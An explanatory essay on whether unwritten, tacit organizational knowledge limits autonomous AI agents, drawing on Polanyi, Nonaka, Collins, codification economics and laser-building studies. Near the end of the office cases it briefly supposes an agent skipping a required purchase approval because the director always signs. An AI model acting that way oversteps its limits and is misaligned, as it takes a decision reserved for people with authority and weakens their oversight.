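# Tacit organizational knowledge as a barrier to autonomous AI agents

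## The argument and the terms it uses

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. His examples included riding a bicycle and recognizing a face. Organizations also depend partly on tacit knowledge. Their staff know why a system has an odd design, which rules they may bend and whom to ask when the manual doesn't cover a problem, and often nobody has recorded any of it. Sociologists, economists and management scholars have studied the subject for decades. It has recently become a question about artificial intelligence too, because companies have begun to give whole tasks to AI systems that work mainly from records. A fair number of researchers, vendors and commentators argue that gaps in those records limit how much such systems can do without supervision.

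### The billing job

Suppose a company's billing system runs several hundred scheduled jobs, small programs that start automatically at fixed times. Some are no longer needed, and an engineer tells an AI agent to delete the unused ones. The agent lists the jobs, reads their code and searches the logs for programs that have read each job's output. One job writes a file that no program has read for eleven months. No other code refers to it. The agent deletes the job and reports that the cleanup went well.

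The accounts team opens that file by hand every year-end, and this time finds that it stopped updating weeks ago. Nobody had written down that the team uses it. The engineers did not know, and the accountants did not think of themselves as users of a scheduled job.

The agent's reasoning was sound given the information it had, and a good engineer in her first week might well have done the same. But most people who had worked through one year-end close at the company would have left the job alone.

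An AI agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, programs and messages, though usage of the term varies. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls "agent" a fuzzy term and defines agents as AI systems "capable of taking autonomous action to accomplish a goal."

Autonomy is how much the agent may decide and carry out before a person checks or approves. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) splits any action that changes the state of a company into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional control after the decision, the execution or both. In the billing case, the engineer's request is the trigger, the agent decides which jobs are unused, and the agent executes the deletions. Nobody controls the decision or the execution.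 If the agent had sent its list to the engineer and waited for approval, it would have done the same analysis with less autonomy. As Marx and colleagues stress, autonomy is separate from difficulty, since a company can give a machine full autonomy over a very simple task.

Local knowledge is what someone must know about one particular organization or system, beyond general professional skill. Professional skill includes knowing what a scheduled job is and how to search a log to find out who reads its output, while the fact that the accounts department at this company opens the file is local knowledge. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook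 problem and that a model could easily learn it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because the job is to recognize macrophages given the way her lab prepares its slides, and next week there will be another small task specific to that lab.

The argument concerns knowledge that is both local and tacit, meaning that it is peculiar to one organization and that people there know it but have not stated it. The billing system's code and logs are local, but they are explicit because someone has recorded them where others can consult them. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit, but it is not peculiar to any organization.

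That overlap includes more than one kind of knowledge. Any of the accountants could have said "we open that file in January" if someone had asked, so this tacit knowledge is merely undocumented. An experienced accountant's sense of which odd balance deserves a second look may be harder to put into words. The economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, calls it a puzzle whether people could codify such knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds according to what keeps it unstated.

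### Four premises

Writers on the subject seldom lay the argument out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it has four premises:

1. Organizations depend on knowledge that is absent from their records.
2. Much of that knowledge passes only through contact with the people who hold it.
3. AI agents lack that contact, or cannot make use of it.
4. An agent that acts without the knowledge makes errors that it does not notice and that cost more than its autonomy saves.

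The conclusion is that unwritten knowledge limits the autonomy of agents, whatever the general ability of the model inside them.

People often state the first premise in a stronger form than the argument needs. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), which proposes a system for capturing company knowledge, holds that the knowledge determining how a firm operates is "overwhelmingly tacit." Its examples are how senior negotiators close deals and which client exceptions are implicit in a contract. It is hard to see how anyone would measure what share of a firm's knowledge is tacit. The argument doesn't require that most of it be, since one unrecorded fact was enough to spoil the billing cleanup.

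The premise also covers knowledge that no single person has. Mollick retells research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped what their own company did, from raw materials to finished goods. The teams found semi-official routes for getting things done and whole processes whose output nobody used. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through one such map. The engineer who ordered the billing cleanup was making a sensible request, because some jobs do produce output that nobody uses. But in the logs, those jobs look the same as jobs that are useful in ways few people notice.

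The argument depends on the second premise, because if an outsider could recover the missing knowledge from traces in the records, contact with people would be convenient but not necessary. Piore describes the sort of case the premise's defenders have in mind. When a factory installs new equipment, the engineers who designed it or the vendor who sold it first run it alongside the plant's own maintenance workers, then gradually hand it over. The workers end up understanding the machine differently from its designers, and have great trouble saying what they are doing. They could not have got that understanding from a manual, because it did not exist until they had worked with the machine. In the billing job, which is a much easier case, contact matters only because nobody wrote the sentence down, and asking the right accountant one question would have been enough, without a year in the building.

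The third premise covers two different failings. An agent may lack contact because nobody gave it an account on the company's chat system, which an administrator can fix in an afternoon, or it may have contact and get nothing from it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which proposes packaging a company's knowledge into units that coding agents can use, makes the stronger claim that autonomous agents "lack the ability to seek clarification through conversation." Taken literally, this is too strong, since an agent with a messaging tool can send a question to anyone. The more serious difficulty is knowing to ask, because nothing in the billing logs suggests that there is anything to ask or that accounts is the department to ask. Patel adds that even after people have explained something, current models have no robust and efficient way to turn the explanation into a lasting skill, as a new employee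 would.

Premise four is a claim about quantities, and a little arithmetic shows what it commits its defenders to. Let *s* be the cost of checking one job with the people who might care about it, *p* the chance that a job which looks unused has a hidden user, and *c* the cost of deleting such a job by mistake. Assuming a check would always find the hidden user, letting the agent delete without one pays as long as

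*p* × *c* < *s*.

If a check takes 15 minutes and one in a hundred apparently unused jobs has a hidden user, deleting jobs without checking saves time unless the average mistake takes more than 25 hours to fix. A mistake will take less time than that to fix for most scheduled jobs, but it could easily take more for a file that the accounts team needs to close the books. The premise can therefore be true of one task and false of another in the same system, even when the agent is the same and knows equally little about both.

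The words "does not notice" belong in the premise because *c* grows with delay. An engineer can restore the job in minutes if somebody spots the deletion the same afternoon, but weeks of output may be missing if nobody spots it until year-end. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, tells its members about agent errors that spread across hundreds of automated actions before employees see them. The agent is also unlikely to catch the deletion itself. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) distinguishes two barriers to using agents in production: agents lack some of the context that determines whether an output is appropriate, and companies lack ways to establish that an output does what somebody intended. Both barriers apply to the billing cleanup. No automated test fails when the job disappears, and the only check is an accountant opening a file several weeks later.

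### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who accept all four premises can still mean different things by the conclusion. The weak claim is that agents are limited because they currently lack access to knowledge they could use if they had it. The strong claim is that some of the knowledge they need can come only from belonging to a human group, so more access would not be enough.

To separate these claims, suppose the billing agent has every file and message the company has, and none of them mentions that the accounts team opens the job's output. They may still contain traces of it. For example, last year's closing workbook might hold a column of figures identical to those in the output file, and an accountant might have written to a colleague one January that the balances were in and she was starting on them. If the weak claim is right, a capable agent that searches this material will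 connect these traces and keep the job, or at least ask the accounts team before changing it. If the archive holds no trace, an accountant can supply the missing fact in one sentence, and from then on the agent will handle that job as well as any colleague would.

A defender of the strong claim can grant nearly all of this. The fact that the accounts department uses the file is easy to record and pass on. But the engineer asked for the deletion of *unused* jobs, and someone has to decide what counts as use. A second job might produce a report that one manager opens every Monday out of habit and never acts on. A third might matter only if the auditors ask an awkward question. Experienced staff tend to agree on whether to delete those jobs, whom to consult first, and whether anybody wants a cleanup so close to year-end, even though they can't cite a rule. They learned to agree by working together,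 and they keep adjusting their judgments. If the strong claim is right, an agent with the complete archive will keep misjudging such cases, and a bigger archive will not help it much.

So the original job alone is a poor test. If the archive holds no trace of the accountants' habit and the agent deletes the job, the result is consistent with both claims, because even an agent with access to every record lacks what nobody recorded. Distinguishing the claims would take results from many jobs, after people have supplied the missing facts. The weak claim would gain support if the agent's errors then fell to the level of an experienced colleague's, and the strong claim would gain support if they leveled off well above it. A plateau would be only limited evidence for the strong claim, though, because a model that is not yet good enough would produce the same result.

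Patel holds roughly this last view, which fits neither claim neatly. He thinks most jobs need a great deal of company-specific skill, which current models cannot learn on the job. He also thinks a truly human-like AI could read a company's entire Slack and Drive in minutes and would be far easier to onboard than a new employee. In his view, the barrier is how today's models learn, and a machine that learned as people do would overcome it without having to belong to the group. This conflicts with the last clause of the argument's conclusion, "whatever the general ability of the model," unless general ability excludes the ability to learn.

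### Who argues for it and who doubts it

The weak claim's supporters are more commercial. OpenAI (2026), launching a platform for company agents called Frontier, wrote that what slows businesses down "isn't model intelligence" and that agents need onboarding and institutional knowledge just as staff do. OpenAI was selling a product to address this problem, so its diagnosis calls for some caution. Marx and colleagues, academics at ETH Zurich, similarly argue that the bottleneck is now the knowledge available to AI systems rather than computing power. *Hivemind* (2026), another proposal for a knowledge-sharing system, attributes most unshared knowledge to structural and behavioral causes, such as people being too busy to explain what they know, and less of it to deliberate concealment. If that is right, organizations could obtain much of this knowledge by asking for it.

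The strong claim predates AI agents. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces it from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 argument that rules cannot capture human know-how through Collins's 1990 argument that expert systems cannot hold knowledge embedded in social practice. In the latest version, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgment formed in the talk of small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. This leaves open whether access to those conversations would be enough for a model to develop the same judgment. The economist David Autor made a related argument about automation in general, that tacit knowledge is a human trait machines will never completely replace. Piore considers that conclusion premature, though not necessarily wrong.

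Some critics dispute the claim that machines cannot have tacit knowledge at all. Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), argues that language models can acquire it in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, as rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behavior. This counts against the older philosophical objection more than against the four premises, because a model could represent all of English grammar implicitly and still have no information about what a company's accounts team does in January. Work by Cho and colleagues bears more directly on the premises. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites it for the finding that language models can extract useful tacit knowledge from experts' behavior. On the other side, the same paper cites a system called PRAXIS as treating undocumented business rules as a limiting factor for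 coding agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied to Patel point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and is less skeptical than Patel that many of the obstacles can be overcome.

Mollick raises the most radical doubt, without quite endorsing it. An agent may not need to know what the staff know in order to do the work. In AI research, general methods with enough computing power have repeatedly beaten systems carefully built around human expertise, a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson. The same may happen in organizations. A company would define what a good result looks like, train agents on results, and let them work out how to achieve them, so the undocumented processes might never need documenting. But somebody would still have to say what a good result is, early enough for the agent to learn from it. For the billing cleanup,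 that judgment comes only once a year, from a department that nobody thought to ask.

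## Kinds of unwritten knowledge, and which can be written down

Giving an agent more access helps only if someone can put the missing knowledge where the agent can reach it. That was easy for the billing file, but it may be impossible for an experienced accountant's sense of which balances look odd. Writers call both kinds "tacit knowledge", which is one reason they disagree about how much of it a manual or a machine could hold.

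### What Polanyi meant

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed his account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) contains his often-quoted line, "we can know more than we can tell." He argued against the idea that scientific knowledge is objective and independent of whoever holds it. In his view, all knowing is a skilled performance by a particular person.

Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, explains the structure of that performance through Polanyi's own examples. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail. He also feels the hammer in his palm and uses that feeling to guide his stroke without attending to it. Polanyi called the carpenter's awareness of the nail focal and his awareness of the hammer subsidiary. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers plays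 clumsily until she turns her attention back to the music. So whatever people rely on to do something stays tacit for as long as they rely on it.

This is why a correct rule can be useless to the person it describes. Polanyi worked out what cyclists do to stay upright. When the bicycle tips by an angle *α* at speed *v*, the rider steers toward the side it is tipping to, along a curve whose radius *r* follows

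*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*.

Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner much. She would have to practice until she could follow it without thinking, and it leaves out many other things she has to respond to. Polanyi made a similar point about anatomy. A student can memorize every bone, artery and nerve and still not know how they fit together inside a body.

His best example for office work is probably the chest X-ray. A medical student in his first classes sees the heart, the ribs and some blotches between them, and suspects the experts of making the rest up. With practice, he comes to see scars, chronic infections and signs of acute disease in similar images. The explanations he hears help, but only as he learns to use them to interpret what he sees.

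Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. To use a map, a traveler has to find where she is on it, find her route, and match the route to the streets and stations around her. To apply Newton's laws to a planet, someone has to take instrument readings and decide whether a gap between the predicted and observed positions matters. A procedures manual also requires someone to judge whether a case is the kind it describes. Polanyi assumed that a person would make these judgments.

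Polanyi's slogan, "we can know more than we can tell," is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, asks whether "can tell" means at any one time or ever. People usually can't tell how they recognize a face, for example. Perhaps they could describe the features they use one at a time but never all together, or perhaps some of what they use can't be described. The difference matters to a company because a patient interviewer will eventually get most of the knowledge that people can describe piece by piece. Polanyi took a middle view, that experts could state some of their clues as maxims but that such a list would not generally be complete.

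### Turning tacit knowledge into documents

Management scholars had a different use for the idea. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which the Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka wrote with Georg von Krogh in 2009, traces the interest to a 1987 chapter by Sidney Winter, who argued that tacit knowledge gives firms a competitive advantage. The reasoning is simple enough: rivals find it hard to copy what nobody has written down. But a firm that wants to spread such knowledge among its own staff has the same trouble as its rivals, and Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi offered a way out in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). They described four conversions:

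- **Socialization**, from tacit to tacit. An apprentice learns by watching a master, imitating and practicing.
- **Externalization**, from tacit to explicit. People put what they know into concepts, models, metaphors or analogies.
- **Combination**, from explicit to explicit. People merge separate bodies of recorded knowledge.
- **Internalization**, from explicit to tacit. People absorb something they have read or heard until they no longer need to look it up.

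A company creates knowledge by repeating this cycle, which spreads one person's skill to a team and then to the whole firm.

Nonaka and Takeuchi's main illustration is a bread machine that the electronics company Matsushita launched in Japan in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel to learn how he kneaded. At first her bread came out quite different from his, even with the same materials. Even after she learned the skill, she could not write a specification, so she gave the engineers the phrase "twisting stretch" and told them to make the propeller move faster or more strongly. The engineers also went to the hotel and kneaded dough. After a year of trial and error, they had added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back while the propeller turned, and the machine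 made good bread. Nonaka and Takeuchi describe this as converting a baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

Tsoukas thinks that Nonaka and Takeuchi misread Polanyi. They treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has articulated yet, and an apprenticeship as another way to deliver what a manual might have contained. Tsoukas argues that when Tanaka, their example of an apprentice, turns her attention to how she kneads, she is no longer kneading but thinking about it. She can then describe the technical part of the skill, but the rest shows only in the bread she makes. He concludes that she drew the engineers' attention to something they had not noticed, much as the baker had done for her, and did not convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. He still thinks people can discuss skills, and they often do, with remarks such as "look at this" or "compare this to that", which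 help a listener who is already engaged in the activity.

His account explains better than theirs why the engineers had to handle the dough themselves, which they would not have needed to do if the phrase "twisting stretch" had contained the knowledge. But Matsushita wanted a machine that made good bread, and it got one. It makes little difference to the customer whether the ribs contain the baker's knowledge or merely do part of his job, at least until unusual flour requires a change to the recipe that no one built in.

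Other critics doubted the evidence. In 2006 the management scholar Stephen Gourlay judged three of the four conversions plausible but found no evidence for any of them that couldn't be explained more simply. Nonaka later described tacit and explicit knowledge as the ends of a continuum. In *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, Kimble points out that this is still far from Polanyi's view that the two are inseparable parts of any act of knowing. Kimble also notes that "tacit" became a label for anything that nobody has codified. The accounts team's use of the billing file is tacit in that looser sense, but Polanyi would hardly have counted it, since any of the accountants could describe it.

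### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new laser, and had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. Collins is interested in how knowledge passes between people, so in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is unstated because of how people deal with one another. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason." Somebody could state it, at least a bit at a time. It covers three situations that call for different remedies.

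Knowledge may be unwritten because people are keeping it secret. A sales manager who knows which discounts head office would forbid has good reason not to list them. Asking her won't help unless she has less to lose by answering.

Knowledge can also go unwritten because nobody thought to mention it. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences", where the person who knows doesn't realize what the other person needs. The billing file is an example. Others can get this kind of knowledge by asking for it, if they know to ask.

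The hardest relational case is knowledge that people don't realize they have. Suppose a clerk always runs a data export before lunch because the colleague who trained her did. This works because the server restarts at one o'clock, and any export still running then fails. If someone asks her whether there is anything special about the export, she will honestly say no. To discover that the timing matters, someone has to watch her work or compare the days when the export succeeded with the days when it failed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether cases like this involve knowledge at all. It discusses scientists who copied a working laser without knowing that the length of one part mattered, and observes that nobody seems to have known about the length. The clerk likewise has a habit that works but doesn't know why. The objection to the word "knowledge" is fair, but the export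 will still fail if her successor starts it too close to one o'clock.

Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks relational tacit knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because it exposes ambiguities in the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. The people who share a secret, for example, may have discussed it at length and even kept minutes, so it is tacit only in relation to everyone else.

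Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle or touch-type, is unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they learned as beginners. Collins attributes this slowdown to the way people work rather than to typing itself. A machine can type without learning where the keys are, and a robot with fast enough reactions might balance a bicycle using Polanyi's formula. Scientists can therefore, in principle, work out and state what the body is doing, even though reading their account won't teach anyone to ride.

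*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has changed the subject from what typists know to what typing involves. It would be strange if a typist's knowledge became less tacit because an engineer had built a typing machine. This seems right as an objection to a theory of knowledge, but a company deciding whether to automate a task is asking what the task involves, and Collins's approach suits that question well. In any case, somatic tacit knowledge matters little for agents that work through files and messages.

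The remaining kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a social group. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of the book, explains that Collins places this knowledge in society itself, where people's brains connect much as neurons connect within one brain, and regards individuals as parasites on it. Collins again uses the example of a master baker. Engineers can mechanize much of what the baker does, but not his judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard depends on what people in a particular place currently expect of bread. Similarly, a martial artist could win a bout by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, because the group determines which moves are right.

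Collins holds that only collective knowledge resists being made explicit in principle. He says that people cannot make it explicit "as far as we can foresee," meaning that no series of small steps leads there from what anyone now understands about social life. He has not proved that no method could exist, and he allows that some genius might explain collective knowledge tomorrow. Whether a machine could pick up such knowledge without anyone explaining it is a separate question.

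He notes that the three kinds usually occur together, so it makes little sense to ask which kind a whole craft or job involves. He also notes that they feel the same to someone who lacks them. An outsider has to spend time with the people who know, whether they are keeping a secret, forgetting to mention something or exercising a judgment that nobody could write down. If a new employee needs a year among colleagues to become useful, this shows that much of what she needed was unwritten, but not that it couldn't have been written down.

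### Is it mostly a matter of cost?

Economists have argued about how much knowledge goes unwritten because of the cost of writing it down. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) take a skeptical view of tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. As Kimble explains, their analysis depends on whether a group has a codebook, an authorized dictionary that lets people interpret its messages and documents. They divide knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what they cannot articulate. They set aside the last kind as "not very interesting."

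Cowan and colleagues write mostly about the middle category, knowledge that people could state but usually don't. Sometimes a codebook exists but nobody opens it, because everyone in the group knows it by heart. Physicists rarely look things up in the textbook, so a visitor may wrongly conclude that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues think many well-known studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake. In other cases there is no codebook, often because people agree about what they are doing and have had no reason to write it down. Cowan and colleagues consider this common in large organizations. A dispute gives people a reason to write, and if somebody has the authority to settle it, the settlement can become a written rule. Otherwise, the group tends to depend on an influential personality.

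Whether to write something down is then a question of costs and benefits. Suppose a note takes *F* hours to write and *m* hours a year to keep correct, and saves *b* hours each time somebody uses it, *n* times a year. Over *T* years it pays if

*T* × (*n* × *b* − *m*) > *F*.

Suppose a note takes two hours to write and an hour a year to maintain, and saves half an hour each time someone uses it. If people use it ten times a year, it recovers the writing time within six months. If they use it twice a year, it never does, because upkeep takes all the time saved. Kimble's discussion of costs supports this. Investment in a codebook should bring increasing returns where the facts are stable, as with a physical process, but the upkeep never ends where they depend on shifting relations between people. New tools also change the calculation. Steinmueller makes the general point in *Economics of knowledge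 codification* that the technologies of codification are themselves open to innovation, so the line between what is tacit and what people can codify moves.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) replied to Cowan and colleagues with three criticisms in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* They argued that Cowan and colleagues had failed to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how). They also objected to the assumption that knowledge is either codifiable or not, because people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character. Their third criticism was that Cowan and colleagues had implied that codification is always progress.

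Xerox's early attempts at knowledge management, which Kimble recounts from earlier research, illustrate the last two criticisms. The company concentrated on how it thought the work should be done and ignored what people had learned from doing it, knowledge that later proved vital. Cowan and colleagues themselves accept that too much codification can lock an organization into obsolete ways of thinking.

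In *The "codification debate" revisited*, Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007) described an impasse and argued that nobody could settle what is codifiable without first distinguishing types of tacit knowledge. Collins's kinds, published in book form three years later, suggest why. The economists' account fits most relational knowledge very well, since this knowledge stays unwritten because somebody would have to spend time, or give something up, to write it. The account explains much less about a shared sense of what is acceptable. An economist studying when firms invest in documents may reasonably set aside knowledge that can't be articulated, but for anyone asking how far an agent can go on documents alone, this removes the most disputed part of the problem.

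### Who knows what, and who may decide

Some of the most useful knowledge in an organization is about what other people know. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term "transactive memory" for the way couples and groups divide up remembering. One partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of tax papers. Together they can draw on more than either remembers, as long as both know who remembers what.

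In a company, part of knowing whom to ask is easy to record. Kimble mentions a 1998 proposal for a "yellow pages" of expertise, which would list staff by subject. But colleagues also know who moved to another department and still remembers how the old pricing worked, who replies to messages, and whose confident answers need checking. Ducatel (1998), in *Learning and skills in the Knowledge Economy*, groups "know-who" with know-how as tacit knowledge, but most know-who seems to be relational in Collins's sense. It stays unwritten because parts of it, such as whose answers need checking, are awkward to publish, and because some of it becomes wrong with every resignation. The billing agent lacked an entry of this sort, with an instruction to ask accounts about anything that might feed into the year-end close.

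Another kind is knowledge of who may decide what. Marx and colleagues class it as normative knowledge, which covers what someone is and isn't allowed to do. They think industry has concentrated on collecting historical data and procedures and has neglected normative knowledge. Even when a company writes such rules down, they can be too vague to follow. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* gives the example of an instruction that complex cases go to a human, which leaves "complex" undefined. A better instruction would say that a person takes over when the system cannot reliably tell whether a customer wants acknowledgment or a concrete remedy.

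Authority also differs from other facts in how people acquire it. An assistant may know exactly what her director would decide and still have no right to decide it. Watching clerks approve refunds of up to $200 doesn't show that they are allowed to. A note from the right manager saying that clerks may approve such refunds gives them that authority, whereas a note about a billing file only describes the file. Informal authority is harder to record. A senior engineer may be able to stop any release by objecting to it, although her job description gives her no such power and her manager would be reluctant to write one that did.

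### Four office cases

The categories are easy to apply to bicycles and bread. Ordinary office knowledge tends to fall under several of them at once.

| Case | Kind | Would a document supply it? | Would a record of past cases? | Would membership of the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer exempt from a rule | Relational: unmentioned or secret | Yes, if it gives the reason and the limits | It shows the pattern, seldom the reason | Yes, while someone remembers the promise |
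| A line of code kept for an old client | Relational, or lost altogether | Yes, if someone wrote it at the time | Often, through old tickets and version history | Only if someone from that time is still there |
| A sense of when a deadline is real | Part relational, part collective | For fixed outside dates only | It gives odds, which go out of date | Yes, better than anything else |
| An approval that is only a formality | Relational, often secret; also a matter of authority | It could, but few would write it | It shows that nobody refuses, not why | Yes, but without permission to skip it |

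A wholesaler might charge a fee on invoices more than 30 days late but never charge one customer, because the founder promised this years ago to settle a quarrel. One line in the customer's file would record the exemption. The invoices would reveal it too, since forty late payments without a fee are unlikely to be an accident. But they won't show whether the promise covers the customer's new subsidiary, or whether it ends when the founder retires. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* calls this sort of omission a boundary gap, meaning that the company has written down what normally happens but not where the rule stops applying. Even someone who knows about the exemption needs a sense of what other customers and colleagues would consider fair to decide when to grant another. That sense is closer to Collins's collective tacit knowledge.

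The line of code is the one case where belonging to the group may not help. Suppose a program rounds prices in an odd way because a client's old accounting software required it in 2014, and the engineer who wrote the line for that reason has left. The current team knows no more about it than a newcomer or an agent does. The explanation may survive in a support ticket that nobody has opened for ten years, which would make the ticket one of the unread codebooks that Cowan and colleagues describe. An agent that searches the whole archive could then know more than the staff. If the ticket is gone, the reason is no longer tacit knowledge, because nobody holds it. The team can still recover it by asking the client, if the client is still in business.

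Knowing which deadlines are firm is a good office example of knowledge that is partly collective. Some deadlines are firm for reasons that anyone could write beside the date, such as a tax filing or a contract penalty. Others are firm because a manager has promised something to someone she can't risk disappointing, and people learn this from the way she asks about progress. A record of past projects would help. If a department's last twenty deadlines slipped by an average of two weeks without consequences, the next one is probably soft. But people keep adjusting the practice that the record describes. If somebody circulates a memo listing the soft deadlines, staff will stop trying to meet them and managers will start calling every date firm, so the memo could become wrong within a month because people read it.

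The formal approval looks like the easiest of the four. A finance director has signed all 400 of the small purchase requests that reached her, usually within a minute. Everybody knows that she doesn't read them, but nobody will write that down because auditors count her signature as a control. The approval log is explicit and complete. If requests had an equal and independent chance of refusal, 400 signatures in a row would put that chance below about 0.75 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But this calculation covers only the requests that people sent. Staff may be holding back doubtful ones because they expect her to refuse them, in which case the approval step prevents some purchases that never appear in the log. Long-serving colleagues would probably know whether this happens. Even if they confirm that she would sign anything, only someone with authority over purchasing can remove the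 step. An agent that went ahead without her signature because she always gives it might be right about the director, but it would still have exceeded its authority.

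## What happened when skilled knowledge had to be passed on

The four office cases above are made-up examples of what a document might leave out. Only real attempts to learn from documents can show how much these gaps matter. Sociologists have closely followed several such attempts, mostly in laboratories and workshops. Collins, the best-known defender of the strong claim, carried out two of these studies.

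### Papers and visits

Early in 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It became known as the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric." Physicists elsewhere had been raising the pressure in their lasers to get more power, but had not got beyond about half an atmosphere. The equipment for a TEA laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

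In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how people in Britain learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America. Because the laser either works or doesn't, he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build it.

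Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, published or unpublished, though several people had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, everyone who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Collins mapped twelve of these links, four of which involved someone moving between the laboratories for a period. Respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

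Visits did not work reliably either. People often went home, built a laser that failed, and had to call or visit again, because the owners of working lasers did not know which features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to follow this advice and couldn't make them. A British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins and the physicist Bob Harrison published a closer account of laser building in 1975. In one of these lasers, the length of an electrical lead mattered, but nobody knew it. Builders who copied a working model closely enough kept the lead short by accident.

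Some of this happened because people withheld knowledge, not because they couldn't express it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities were competing with one another, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Early articles on the laser were mainly claims of priority, so they are a poor test of how much documents can convey.

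A better test was under way when Collins wrote. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out, but even a success would have depended partly on the phone call.

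His sample leaves another gap. He found laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, a method that could easily miss a group that had worked from journals and talked to nobody. He looked for isolated groups in three other ways and found none. But those checks were weak. Of the seven laboratories he already knew about, a questionnaire to every physics department located three, a search of grant applications located four, and a search of citations located one. If an isolated group was as easy to find as the seven were, and each check was independent of the others, the chance that all three would miss it was

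4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. Collins made no claim that building the laser from print was impossible. He pointed out that somebody might reinvent it without reading anything, and that a British and a French laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

### What the visitors learned

The laser study shows that contact helped but gives little detail about what people got from it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, comes closer to explaining this because he could watch and interview the people who had made the visits.

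The quality factor of a material, or *Q*, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high *Q*. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second and its vibration takes *t* seconds to shrink to half its original size, then

*Q* = π × *f* × *t* / ln 2.

The sapphire crystals in the study vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that rate, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve with a *Q* of 400 million, and just under two minutes with a *Q* of 20 million.

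Physicists wanted materials with a high *Q* for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. Some doubted the Russian results.

To take the measurement, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber around it, sets it vibrating and records how the vibration decays. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air. Almost every mistake therefore lowers the result, and an experimenter who repeatedly gets the same low value may conclude that it is correct.

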